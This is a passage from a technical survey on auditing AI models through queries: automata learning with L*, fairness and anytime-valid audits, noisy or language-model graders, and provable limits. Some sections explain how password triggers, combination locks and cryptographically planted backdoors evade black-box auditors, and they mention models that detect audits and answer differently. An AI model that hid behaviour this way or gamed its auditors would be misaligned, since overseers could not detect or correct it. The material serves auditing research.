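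The version published in October 2026, *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (2026), gives a figure of 3%. For 118 violations, black-box checking needed an average of 4,047 queries, while full learning needed 251,733. Black-box checking also worked on systems too large to learn completely, and an average run found 278 of the 310 known violations. One controller has 3,966 states, but hypotheses with an average of 14 states were enough to show that it broke 5 of its 17 rules.

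The researchers also tried random testing that kept a record of the sequences it had already used. On 48 violations, they gave it ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed queries. Black-box checking found all 48 every time, while random testing found 32 in at least one of 50 repetitions and only 17 in all 50.

Black-box checking loses most of its advantage over full learning when a system satisfies its rules. Across 43 fully learned systems that satisfied at least one rule, it took an average of 92% of the queries that full learning took. This comparison also leaves out the step that takes the most queries, which is testing a hypothesis that is already correct. The researchers could stop as soon as the hypothesis was correct because they had the true automaton, but a real auditor wouldn't have it and would need to keep testing.

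All 77 systems were deterministic simulations rather than AI models, so the percentages are not a forecast for audits of language models. The method needs only a rule, an alphabet and repeatable answers, and the rule may come from the developer's policy.

### Estimating a number from a known class

The obvious way to estimate a model's failure rate is random sampling. By a standard bound, 738 random tests are enough to estimate any model's rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. For one percentage point, 18,445 are enough, because the number of tests given by the bound grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error.

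In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) asked whether an auditor who knows the hypothesis class can do better. The audited model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and the auditor estimates the difference between two groups' approval rates. She also knows how the applicants in each group are distributed, so she can calculate this difference for any hypothesis.

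After each answer, the auditor discards the hypotheses that contradict it. She stops when the largest and smallest differences among the remaining hypotheses are at most 2ε apart, and reports the midpoint, which is then wrong by at most ε. If *V* is the set of remaining hypotheses, the number of queries she still needs in the worst case is

Cost(*V*) = 0 if the values in *V* span at most 2ε, and otherwise 1 + min over *x* of max over *y* of Cost(*V* after input *x* gets answer *y*)

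The auditor picks the input whose worst possible answer leaves the fewest queries still to make. In the cutoff example with ε = 0.1, the auditor needs at most 2 queries. Yan and Zhang proved that no deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case.

For a class *H* with |*H*| members, they showed that Cost(*H*) is at most on the order of ln|*H*|/ε², and also at most on the order of θ · ln|*H*| · ln(1/ε), where θ measures how widely the disagreements between similar hypotheses are spread over the inputs. When θ is small, the second bound is far lower at high precision, because reducing ε tenfold multiplies the number of queries random sampling needs by 100 but adds only about 2.3 to ln(1/ε).

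Finding the best input is computationally intractable in general, so Yan and Zhang also give a practical algorithm. It proposes one hypothesis and chooses a set of test inputs. If the model's outputs match the hypothesis on all of them, every hypothesis still possible has nearly the same approval gap, and the audit ends. If not, the auditor has a counterexample and the algorithm proposes another hypothesis. Together, the tests serve as an equivalence query about the approval gap alone.

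Whether choosing inputs beats random sampling depends on the class of models. For linear classifiers with *d* input features and normally distributed applicants, an optimal auditor needs about the smaller of *d* and 1/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 features and ε = 0.01, choosing inputs is clearly better. But if the class can label far more than 1/ε² inputs in every possible way, in some cases no method does much better than random sampling. For most purposes, large language models are such a class.

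Certainty can also require far more queries than high confidence. If a model may treat each of *n* applicants independently, a deterministic auditor needs more than *n*/2 queries to guarantee an error below 25 points. Random sampling achieves this with 90% probability, using a number of queries that doesn't depend on *n*. However, the deterministic guarantee covers every model in the class that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries, including one that a company might substitute later.

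Later work supports a cautious reading. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) describes Yan and Zhang's approach as mainly reconstructing the full model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that even an auditor who chooses every query needs more queries as the class of comparisons becomes more complex.

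In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to language models by replacing the known class with small stand-in models. The fairness gap they measure is the difference between two groups in how well the audited model ranks positive examples above negative ones. They train one stand-in to have the largest gap consistent with the audited model's answers so far and another to have the smallest, then query the audited model on the inputs where the two disagree most.

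| Audited model | Permitted error | Queries with chosen inputs | Queries with stratified random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| toxicity classifier with a planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| toxicity classifier with a planted bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging professions from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging professions from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

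These are the points at which the average error over 20 runs fell below the limit. The researchers could measure that error because they already knew the true gap. An auditor who doesn't know it must rely on the interval between the two stand-ins, which is trustworthy only if some stand-in could imitate the audited model well. Yan and Zhang's theorem assumes this, but nobody has proved it for GPT-4.1-mini.

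### Choosing tests as the results come in

Red-teamers choose each test after seeing the last result and stop when they like, which invalidates ordinary statistics. Someone who keeps recalculating a p-value as results arrive will eventually reject a true hypothesis. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* by treating the audit as a series of bets.

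Suppose a developer claims that a model answers at least 85% of questions correctly in every group that makes up at least 5% of its inputs. The auditor starts with one unit of pretend money. Before each test she picks a group she suspects and draws a random question from it. She bets that the model's accuracy there is only 60%, so the result multiplies her money by the ratio of its probabilities under the two figures:

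- a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67;
- a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71.

If the true accuracy is exactly 85%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 2.67 + 0.85 × 0.71 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. If the accuracy is higher, she loses on average. As long as the developer's claim holds, she can't expect a profit, however she chooses groups or decides when to stop. By Ville's inequality, the chance that her money ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. For a false-alarm rate α, the threshold is 1/α.

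Five wrong answers in ten tests would bring the money to about 23.6. The auditor could stop there and report that the claim is false, even if she had planned 50 tests and changed groups after every answer. The 5% is the chance of a false alarm. She went looking for hard questions, so five errors in ten tests don't show how often the model fails overall.

Zhou and colleagues' best-performing version replaces the fixed 60% with an estimate from earlier results. It also divides the money among bets that start at different times, because an auditor may need a while to find the weak group.

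A second bet allows a model to pass. This bet is against the claim that the auditor's search picks only failing groups from some test *m* onwards. Right answers now earn money, and the model passes if the total reaches 20. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this claim is useful before test *m*. They also prove that, as *m* grows, passing becomes equivalent to having no failing group, but only if the search would eventually settle on a failing group whenever one exists.

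Their experiments show why this condition matters. They simulated a model's right and wrong answers to 448 graduate-level science questions, with chemistry as the weak subject. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it in 15 to 25 tests. An automated auditor that had to find it from the text of the questions needed more tests, but did much better than auditors with fixed sampling plans, which often passed models that had the planted weakness. Those passes were statistically correct, since the searches had failed to find the weakness, but a reader could easily think they meant the model was sound.

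The researchers also audited a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to sample most often from those with the lowest agreement.

These guarantees don't cover rare triggers, such as ten administrator claims in a row, because sessions containing them make up far less than the 5% minimum for a group. If the auditor writes her own test inputs instead of drawing them from real use, the result applies to her mix of inputs.

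### What the auditor can report

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare an audit to a legal case. The hypothesis under test is like a legal presumption, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it. If a regulator presumes that a model is safe, an inconclusive audit leaves it on the market. If the regulator presumes that it is unsafe, the same evidence keeps it off. A report should therefore state the presumption as well as the result. With invented figures, the methods would support statements like these:

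| Method | If the auditor finds a problem | If she finds none |
|---|---|---|
| black-box checking | "In the attached session, the assistant disclosed a record to an unverified caller." | "The assistant obeys the rule, provided that it is deterministic and has at most 12 states." |
| random sampling | "The failure rate is 8%, plus or minus 5 points, on inputs drawn from last month's traffic, with 95% confidence." | "We saw no failures in 738 tests, so the failure rate on such inputs is below 5%, with 95% confidence." |
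| active fairness auditing | "The approval gap is 12 points, plus or minus 2, if the model is a linear classifier." | "The approval gap is 0 points, plus or minus 2, if the model is a linear classifier." |
| anytime-valid auditing | "Accuracy is below 85% in some group that makes up at least 5% of inputs. The false-alarm rate of this test is at most 5%." | "From test 40 onwards, our search was not consistently finding groups with accuracy below 85%." |

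## What if the answers are random or sometimes wrong?

L\* treats every answer in its table as final, so one wrong answer can change the automaton it builds. Each distinct row becomes a state, so a wrong answer can make L\* add a state that doesn't exist, by making a row look new, or merge two real states, by making their rows look the same.

In this example, the assistant grants a forbidden request after two claims in a row. The letter *a* stands for a claim and *b* for any other message. If the auditor starts with two columns, the empty test and the test *a*, each history has two answers.

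| History | Correct answers | If she records *aa* as no | If she records *b* as yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| *a* | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| *b* | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

With correct answers, the row for *a* is new, and L\* goes on to find all three states. If the auditor wrongly records "no" for *aa*, the three rows match and L\* proposes a single state that never grants. The error hides the flaw by merging the state after one claim with the starting state.

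If she instead records a yes for *b*, L\* adds a state for a conversation of one ordinary message, and the finished automaton has four states. In a conversation of only ordinary messages, it predicts a grant after every odd-numbered message, so one wrong answer has produced infinitely many wrong predictions. Wu (2020) explains in *Learning DFAs from Confidence Oracles* that if a learner judges a transition by a single history, a few wrong answers can redirect it, and the mistake then affects every sequence that passes through that transition.

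The remedy depends on the source of the error. If the audited model's replies vary at random, the auditor can repeat each query. If the grader (the person or program that labels the replies) always misjudges one kind of reply, the auditor needs evidence from a source other than the grader. If the grader can't decide how to label a reply, the auditor needs an algorithm that can work with missing labels.

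### Repeating each query

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so given the same messages, it can refuse a request in one run and grant it in the next. The auditor can run each query several times and record the majority answer. Sakakibara showed in 1991 that this method works for query-learning algorithms in general, as Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) recount in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*.

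Suppose each answer is wrong with probability η, which is below one half, and the repeats are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of *r* answers is wrong with probability at most e^(−2*r*(½ − η)²). For *Q* queries, the chance that any majority is wrong is at most *Q* times this. To keep that total below δ, the auditor needs

*r* ≥ ln(*Q*/δ) / (2(½ − η)²)

With an error rate of 10%, the denominator is 0.32. The table gives the repeats that keep the total chance of failure below 5%.

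| Queries | Repeats of each query | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (the two-claims example) | 17 | 187 |
| 2,000 | 34 | 68,000 |
| 52,850 (the invented audit with 50 states) | 44 | 2,325,400 |

Without repeats, the chance that all 11 answers in the two-claims example would be right is only 31%. The number of repeats per query grows slowly with the number of queries, but at ten seconds a run, the 50-state audit would still take about nine months instead of six days. The number of repeats also rises steeply as the error rate approaches one half. At 40%, even the 11 queries need 270 repeats each.

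The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the model behaves as it normally would. It fails if earlier probes alter later answers, or if the model detects the audit and deliberately answers differently.

### How a vote can hide harm

When the model itself is random, a majority vote shows whether it usually behaves a certain way, but a safety auditor often needs to know whether it ever does, or how often.

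Suppose a certain message makes the assistant reveal a password with probability 1 in 1,000. An auditor who sends the message 17 times has a 98% chance of never seeing the password. If she sees it once, she still records a no, because she goes by the majority of the runs.

Even without a vote, L\* can leave out behaviour that an audit should find. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) tested the PAC version of the algorithm on automata with various kinds of added noise. When the noise was random, L\* often learned an automaton closer to the original than the noisy version was, but it did poorly when the noise had structure. It could also eliminate "pathological behaviours" that followed a regular pattern. This counts as a success in the experiments, where the goal is to recover the original automaton, but an audit needs to learn the model with its pathologies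 included.

The auditor can instead record a yes if the behaviour occurs in any run. If a query produces a disclosure once in a thousand runs on average, she needs 2,995 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But if the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, those runs will produce about 30 false alarms and about three real disclosures, so somebody has to read the flagged transcripts. One confirmed disclosure is enough to record a yes in the cell, however many other runs are clean.

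The auditor can also put the rate itself in the cell. Wu suggests rescaling such rates to run from −1 to 1, so that the sign gives the verdict and the size gives the confidence. On this scale, a disclosure rate of one in a thousand becomes −0.998, an almost certain no, so an automaton that matches only the signs would still miss it. The auditor has to set the boundary between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" according to the harm, and it may be one in a million instead of one half. She also needs many runs to tell such low rates apart. If she accepts a 5% risk of error either way, distinguishing a history with a rate of one in a thousand from one with two in a thousand takes around 30,000 runs of each.

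A probabilistic automaton stores these rates in its states. For the two-claims assistant, it might show a 0.1% chance of a grant after one claim and a 95% chance after two, whereas a vote would show only "no" and "yes". As with GPT-2, the learner needs a rule for when two lists of probabilities count as equal. The algorithm in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019) needs an interface that returns the probabilities, so an auditor who receives only text has to estimate them from repeated runs.

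### A grader that always makes the same mistake

Suppose the assistant openly grants the second claim but answers each consecutive claim after it with a link to the forbidden document, and the grader mistakes the link for a refusal. The grader then records a no every time *aaa* is run. L\* would return a four-state automaton in which the assistant grants the second claim and refuses all later ones. The table would be closed and consistent, and repeating the queries a thousand times would not change it.

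Angluin and her colleagues call an error persistent if the same query gets the same wrong answer every time. They studied the worst case, in which an adversary chooses which membership queries get wrong answers. But equivalence queries still get correct answers, and the membership errors affect only a finite set of sequences. They measure this set by its table-size *L*, the number of sequences plus the sum of their lengths. For example, wrong answers about three different ten-message conversations give *L* = 3 + 30 = 33.

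Their main result uses a property called closure under finite exceptions. A hypothesis class has this property if changing the verdicts on finitely many items always gives another member of the class, whose size is at most polynomial in the size of the original and of the list of changes. Finite automata have this property. In the two-claims example, if the grader's only mistake is a yes for *b*, a five-state automaton reproduces all the grader's answers. It has the three correct states, a separate starting state, and a state for the conversation *b*.

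Angluin and colleagues proved that if a class with this property can be learned in polynomial time from correct answers, it can still be learned when some membership answers are wrong, in time that also grows polynomially with *L*. The membership answers describe a slightly altered automaton, while the counterexamples describe the true one. Their algorithm, LearnAnyway, therefore treats the counterexamples as correct and replaces any stored answer that a counterexample contradicts. The hypothesis that the teacher finally accepts is exactly correct.

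Neither of the theorem's conditions is easy to meet in an audit. A grader that misreads one kind of reply does so in every conversation where that reply occurs, and the number of such conversations is unlimited. Even if conversations end after ten messages, with 20 message types there are 512 billion ten-message conversations that end with any given type.

The auditor also needs correct counterexamples. If she uses the same grader to look for them, its mistake hides them too. In the example with the link, a test of *aaa* would seem to confirm the wrong automaton. She needs evidence that doesn't depend on the grader, such as a log of the documents the assistant shared.

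Persistent errors do less harm when they are scattered at random. Angluin and colleagues describe a method by Ron and Rubinfeld that learns automata despite high rates of such errors, by using the answers to related queries to correct one another. The method gives a PAC guarantee for inputs drawn uniformly. A grader's blind spot, however, is systematic and likely to affect the answers to related queries in the same way.

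The learner can also treat answers as assumptions and drop some when they conflict, as in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (2023). In a test on a small standard language, the learner had to drop more assumptions and ask more queries as the error rate rose.

### A grader that can't decide

In 1992 Lang and Baum reported a failed attempt to teach a neural network to recognise handwritten digits by asking people about images the algorithm chose. A typical query showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent. An auditor's grader faces a similar problem when an assistant refuses a request and then supplies half of the forbidden details.

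This failure led Angluin and colleagues to study teachers that may answer "I don't know", using two standards of success. The lenient standard lets the final hypothesis classify the undecided items in any way, which is reasonable for a blur that nobody could identify. The strict standard requires it to classify them correctly too. A safety audit often needs the strict standard, because a reply's dangerous content may be too technical for the grader to judge easily.

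"Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries" shows that any class learnable in polynomial time despite wrong answers is also learnable in polynomial time despite missing ones, and leaves open whether the reverse holds. This is a good reason to let a grader abstain instead of making it guess.

Some rules stay easy to learn even when many answers are missing. In *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, Angluin and Slonim studied rules such as "the assistant complies if the message is urgent and cites a manager, or if it claims to come from a doctor". For a rule with *m* alternatives and *n* possible features, their method needs on the order of *mn*² queries on average, even if half of the membership queries go unanswered. But the missing answers must be random, and the learner still needs correct answers to equivalence queries.

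For automata, blank cells make it unclear which rows match. A row with a blank in one column can match both a row with a 0 there and a row with a 1, although those two rows don't match each other. The learner has to decide which state that row's history belongs to, and each such decision affects the others. Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026) note in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* that it is NP-hard to decide whether an automaton with a given number of states can fit all the definite verdicts. This means that no known method is fast in every case.

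Their algorithm keeps the answers in a tree, as L# does, and uses a constraint solver to find the smallest automaton that fits them. It solved almost all of a standard set of benchmarks within 200 seconds each, while an earlier program based on L\* solved only about half.

A teacher who can't give a verdict may still know something useful. Stan and colleagues let the teacher add facts of the form "if the first sequence is accepted, so is the second". For example, a grader may be unsure whether a vague reply counts as a disclosure, but know that if it does, a longer reply containing the same details does too. The learner gives these facts to a solver along with the definite answers. A counterexample can then be a pair of sequences linked by such a fact, where the hypothesis accepts the first but rejects the second.

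The learner can return any automaton that meets the conditions, so an auditor who wants to know what a model does would have to resolve the undecided cases.

### Language models as teachers

Automated audits often use a language model as the grader. Several studies have measured how well language models answer membership queries about rules the researchers already knew. The language model in these studies is the teacher, not the system being audited, but its mistakes are a guide to those of an automated grader.

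In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) asked the language model Mixtral-8x7B about a robot that moves over coloured tiles. The robot must avoid lava, reach a charger, and dry off before charging if it has been in water. When the model had to answer yes or no, it often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then made up an answer. The researchers then allowed "unsure" as an answer, and the learned automata improved.

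L\* suffered more from made-up answers than a learner that asked only about sequences on which two small candidate automata disagreed. Many of L\*'s queries have little effect on the final result if answered correctly, but each is another chance for an error. The researchers knew of no version of L\* that could accept "unsure", so in their L\* experiments they recorded it as a no. If an auditor did the same with the question "is this reply harmful?", every reply the grader could not judge would count as safe.

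Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024), in *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, define a teacher that may give wrong membership answers but always returns correct counterexamples. Their 2026 paper, *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, shows why voting over repeated answers can't make such a teacher reliable. They asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times whether each of a set of binary numbers was divisible by three. For several numbers, most of the answers were wrong.

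When the model answers a query correctly less than half the time, taking a majority vote over more answers makes the result worse. If it is correct 40% of the time, a single answer is wrong with probability 60%, the majority of 17 answers with probability 80%, and the majority of 101 with probability 98%.

The same paper compares five ways of getting answers from GPT-4o. It also introduces CAPAL, an algorithm for learning automata from a teacher with persistent errors.

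| How GPT-4o answered | Wrong answers | Automata that L\* learned exactly | Automata that CAPAL learned exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| directly | 15.6% | 7% | 25% |
| after reasoning step by step | 6.8% | 39% | 57% |
| after reasoning, with a second pass to check it | 4.4% | 43% | 68% |
| after reasoning, with similar sequences as examples | 4.7% | 54% | 82% |
| by writing a program that checks every sequence | 1.3% | 68% | 93% |

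An error rate of 1.3% still made L\* fail on about a third of the automata. The overall error rate also doesn't determine how many automata the algorithms learn. A second pass led to slightly fewer errors than similar examples did, but both algorithms learned more automata with the examples than with the second pass.

CAPAL compares two histories on a batch of follow-up tests and counts how often the answers differ, so a single differing answer doesn't split them. If each answer is wrong with probability η, the answers for two histories in the same state will still differ on about 2η(1 − η) of the tests, which is 18% for an error rate of 10%. CAPAL assigns the histories to different states only if their answers differ more often than this by some margin. In one worked example with a 10% error rate, the threshold was 30%.

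For a safety audit, this test has the same weakness as a majority vote. Suppose two histories really differ on one follow-up test in 20, because that test contains a trigger. With a 10% error rate, their answers will disagree on about 21% of the tests on average. This is well below the 30% threshold, so CAPAL will usually merge them. It can separate them later only if somebody supplies a counterexample.

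Correct counterexamples also let CAPAL overcome persistent errors. In the worked example, the target accepts sequences with an even number of *a*s, and the teacher wrongly says yes to the sequence *a*. CAPAL's first hypothesis has the right two states but accepts in both. The counterexample *a* comes with its true verdict, which replaces the wrong answer, and the next hypothesis is correct.

Chen and colleagues also tested a source of counterexamples that sometimes failed to return one. When it missed up to 10% of the time, CAPAL typically succeeded in 80–95% of runs. Asking the source up to four times brought the success rate close to 100%, because the chance of four independent misses is at most one in 10,000. An auditor who repeats a search can't expect as much improvement, because the search's misses are rarely independent.

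Membership queries may not be worth asking if the teacher makes too many errors. In both the 2024 and the 2026 experiments, once the error rate passed about 18%, an algorithm that learned only from counterexamples could be more efficient than the ones that also used membership queries.

The researchers disagree about using a program as the teacher. Chen and colleagues got their lowest error rate with a program, and a program always gives the same answer to the same query. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues decided against it because running arbitrary code is a security risk and the language model may invent parts of the rule that the description leaves out. The program would then repeat the error on every sequence it affects. Programs are probably most useful to an auditor for checking narrow facts, such as whether a reply contains a secret string she planted.

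More detailed answers don't remove the need for counterexamples either. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* considers a teacher that also reports which next symbols can still lead to an accepted sequence. Even with this information, no learner can identify automata exactly in polynomial time from membership queries alone.

In *CEDAR* (2026), Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi obtained counterexamples by running an agent in Minecraft. GPT-5.5 answered membership queries about instructions such as collecting diamonds but sleeping at night, and CAPAL turned the answers into automata that controlled the agent. When a learned skill failed in the game, the recorded run became a counterexample. For some rules, people also supplied counterexamples. With the learned rule, the agent found a diamond and slept at night in all five trials. Two agents that wrote their own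 code never did both in the same trial, with or without automatic checks of the rule.

The combined automaton is guaranteed to satisfy the rule that CAPAL learned, but that rule may differ from what the user meant. If the alphabet lacks a symbol for something the instruction depends on, a run in the game can look successful even though the agent ignored part of the instruction. No counterexample then appears, and the learner keeps the wrong automaton.

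## Which behaviours can stay hidden from any affordable set of probes?

Even if the audited model never changes and every answer is correct, a behaviour can be too rare for an auditor to find. The number of probes she needs also depends on how much she can learn from a failed probe about where to look next, which is almost nothing when the trigger is a secret password.

### Angluin's adversary argument

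In 1988 Angluin worked out how many queries it can take to find a secret *n*-bit string when each equivalence query must propose one of the 2ⁿ candidates.

Angluin imagined an adversary that acts as the teacher but has not yet chosen a secret string. The adversary keeps a list of the strings that are still possible. While at least two remain, it answers "no" to a membership query about string *x*. It also answers "no" to an equivalence query that proposes *x*, and returns *x* as the counterexample, since *x* is in the hypothesis but not in the target. In both cases it then crosses *x* off the list.

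Every answer is true for every string still on the list, so the adversary never contradicts itself. Each query removes at most one string, and the learner may therefore need 2ⁿ − 1 queries. Two further types of query in Angluin's paper do no better. A subset query asks whether the target contains everything in a proposed set, and a disjointness query asks whether the two have nothing in common. With *n* = 2, the game could go like this:

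| Query | Answer | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| membership: is 00 in the target? | no | 01, 10, 11 |
| equivalence: is the target exactly {01}? | no, counterexample 01 | 10, 11 |
| disjointness: do {10} and the target have nothing in common? | yes | 11 |

The auditor gains nothing from the fact that a real model's secret is fixed before the audit starts. Whatever plan she follows, the adversary's answers leave some particular string as the secret, and a model with that secret would have given her the same answers. Guessing at random doesn't help either. If every *n*-bit string is equally likely, *q* different guesses find the secret with probability *q*/2ⁿ. For a 40-bit secret, a million guesses succeed about one time in a million.

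The argument depends on which questions the learner may ask. The learner can't use the earlier shortcut of proposing the empty set, because that set is not one of the candidates. But Angluin points out that a single superset query is enough to find the secret string. This query asks whether a proposed set contains the whole target, and if it doesn't, the teacher must return an item that the set leaves out. The learner can propose a set containing any one string, and if that string isn't the secret, the teacher must return the secret as the counterexample.

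In an audit, a superset query would be the claim "the model does this only on the following inputs", put to someone who must give an exception if one exists. Nobody can answer that for a language model, but the comparison suggests that an auditor who is making no progress should look for a different kind of access before running more probes. Better queries don't always help, though. Angluin describes an artificial class of *N* targets that may still take *N* − 1 queries to identify, even with any combination of the paper's six query types.

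### The combination lock

The same argument applies to automata. A combination lock is an automaton that accepts only one sequence, like the one for the secret password.

A behaviour can have a very short description and still be practically impossible to find. With 20 message types and a combination of ten messages, the lock has only 12 states but about 10 trillion possible combinations. Trying them all at ten seconds a session would take over three million years. If a teacher supplied counterexamples, L\* with Rivest and Schapire's search would need at most about 3,100 membership queries.

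The lock is hard to open because it gives no sign of progress before the last message. If the model's reply changed slightly after each correct message, the auditor could find the first message in at most 20 attempts, the second in another 20, and the whole combination in at most 200. The difficulty of finding a hidden behaviour in a real model therefore depends heavily on whether a near miss looks different from a complete miss.

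### Srivastava's bounds

Many triggers are less exact than a password, and an auditor may know only roughly how often one occurs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives bounds from this frequency. The trigger appears in a fraction ε of test inputs and a fraction δ of inputs in real use. The unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one unless the trigger is present, in which case the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by *L*. The auditor runs *m* tests and estimates the expected harm in real use.

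An auditor who samples passively draws her tests at random from the test distribution. Whatever estimation method she uses, its average error on at least one of the two models is at least

(δ*L*/4) · (1 − ε)^*m*

The factor (1 − ε)^*m* is the probability that none of her tests contains the trigger. When that happens, the safe and the unsafe model produce the same transcript, so she must give both the same estimate, although their true values differ by at least δ*L*.

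Suppose the trigger appears in one test session in a million but in 10% of real sessions, and always causes harm when it appears. After 100,000 tests, the formula gives an unavoidable error of about 2.3 percentage points. To meet the trigger at least once with probability 1 − η, she needs about

ln(1/η)/ε

tests. For a trigger with a frequency of one in a million and a probability of 95%, that comes to about 3 million tests, or almost a year at ten seconds each.

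An auditor can often avoid this limit by choosing her inputs. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car's test data contain little snow, but its owner lives in a snowy region. An auditor who anticipates this problem can test the car in snow.

Srivastava also derives a bound for adaptive auditors, who choose each input after seeing the earlier answers. The proof scatters the trigger over the inputs at random, so that each new input has probability ε of containing it, whatever the auditor has seen so far. As in Angluin's argument, choosing cleverly gains her nothing. Her chance of finding the trigger in *m* queries is at most *m*ε, and her worst-case average error is at least

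(ε*L*/4) · (1 − *m*ε)

This floor is extremely low, at most one in four million when ε is one in a million. An auditor who ran no tests and declared the model safe would be wrong by only about ε*L* on average, because a randomly scattered trigger is as rare in real use as in testing. Srivastava acknowledges this limit. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an adaptive audit can overlook a large risk.

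A large risk can escape an adaptive auditor only if the people who trigger the behaviour know something she doesn't. Srivastava creates this gap in knowledge using a standard but unproved cryptographic assumption, that some functions are infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Whoever holds the key can make every real input a trigger (δ = 1), while no efficient auditor without it can tell the safe model from the unsafe one much better than by guessing. If the auditor has only black-box access, then by Angluin's argument a plain password known to the attackers would create the same gap without any unproved assumption.

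Srivastava contrasts these limits with a result for auditors who can use a probe, which detects from the model's internals whether the trigger condition is active. If the probe is 90% accurate on both triggers and other inputs, the auditor needs about 62,000 samples by the theorem's formula to get an estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence, however rare the trigger is in testing. But the theorem also assumes that she has samples from real use. She could run the model on those and measure the harm directly, which takes 738 samples by the standard bound for random sampling, so the advantage in this comparison comes from having samples from real use rather than from the probe.

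### What cryptography can hide

A password stops protecting a behaviour once somebody finds it, for instance in a log. Cryptography can hide behaviours more thoroughly.

Angluin and Kharitonov (1995), in *When won't membership queries help?*, studied a learner who can make membership queries and see random labelled examples, and must then predict the label of one new example. They compared this learner to a codebreaker. If the target is the set of encrypted messages that decrypt to "yes", making a membership query is the same as having a message decrypted. Cryptographers have designed systems that should stay secure even if an attacker can have chosen messages decrypted before facing a new one. An efficient learner for any hypothesis class that contains the decryption rules of such a system would break the encryption.

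Several ordinary-looking classes are rich enough for behaviours to stay hidden from any practical set of probes, including general logical formulas, shallow circuits of threshold units (a basic kind of neural network), and combinations of several finite automata. Membership queries do allow efficient prediction of a single automaton, but a combination can describe some behaviours far more compactly. If a behaviour occurs only when ten separate ten-state automata all accept, one automaton for the whole rule may need as many as 10 billion states. L\* would still work in principle, but the number of queries grows with the size of that single automaton.

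For these classes, a minimally adequate teacher would not solve the auditor's problem. If a learner can efficiently identify a class from membership and equivalence queries, it can also efficiently predict that class from membership queries and random examples. Angluin and Kharitonov showed that such prediction is infeasible here if the encryption is secure. These results concern whole classes, so an auditor may still find particular members easy to learn. Such proofs also tend to need unproved assumptions. *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* points out that proving a related result without one would also prove P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve.

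In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues applied cryptography to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants and can later switch on. In their example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

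"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient auditor with black-box access can find an input on which the altered classifier and the original differ, even if she can query both. If she obtains some inputs that trigger the backdoor, she still can't produce a new one. If the backdoor instead relied on a fixed password, an auditor who found the password could reuse it on any input.

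For some simple training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an auditor with the complete model and its training data can still be unable to tell whether the model contains a backdoor. The trainer can plant such a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. They regard this as a proof of concept, and it doesn't cover the way companies train large language models, but it shows that access to the weights is not always enough to detect a backdoor. One remedy they discuss is to verify the training process itself, including the source of its random numbers, instead of searching the finished model.

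### When structure makes search cheap

All these results rely on rules for which a failed probe reveals little about what other probes would find. When the rules have more structure, as with Angluin's monotone formulas, an auditor can rule out many possibilities at once. In a monotone rule, adding a feature to a message can change the answer from no to yes, but never the reverse. Such a rule can be written as a list of feature sets, and the answer is yes when the message contains every feature in at least one set.

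Suppose an assistant gives out a customer's address if a message mentions an emergency and names a police officer, or if the message claims to come from a courier. The auditor tracks these three features and two others, whether the message is in French and whether it is long. She starts with the hypothesis that the assistant never gives out the address, and the teacher returns a counterexample that has every feature except the courier claim. She removes one feature at a time and leaves it out if the assistant still gives out the address.

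| Features in the message | Address given? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| police officer, French, long | no | the emergency is necessary |
| emergency, French, long | no | the police officer is necessary |
| emergency, police officer, long | yes | French is unnecessary |
| emergency, police officer | yes | length is unnecessary |

Four membership queries have given her one complete alternative. She needs only one pass because the rule is monotone, so if the assistant refuses without the emergency, it will also refuse when she removes further features. She adds the alternative to her hypothesis and asks another equivalence query. If the next counterexample is in French and mentions a courier and a police officer, she reduces it to the courier alone with three more queries, and the teacher accepts her next hypothesis.

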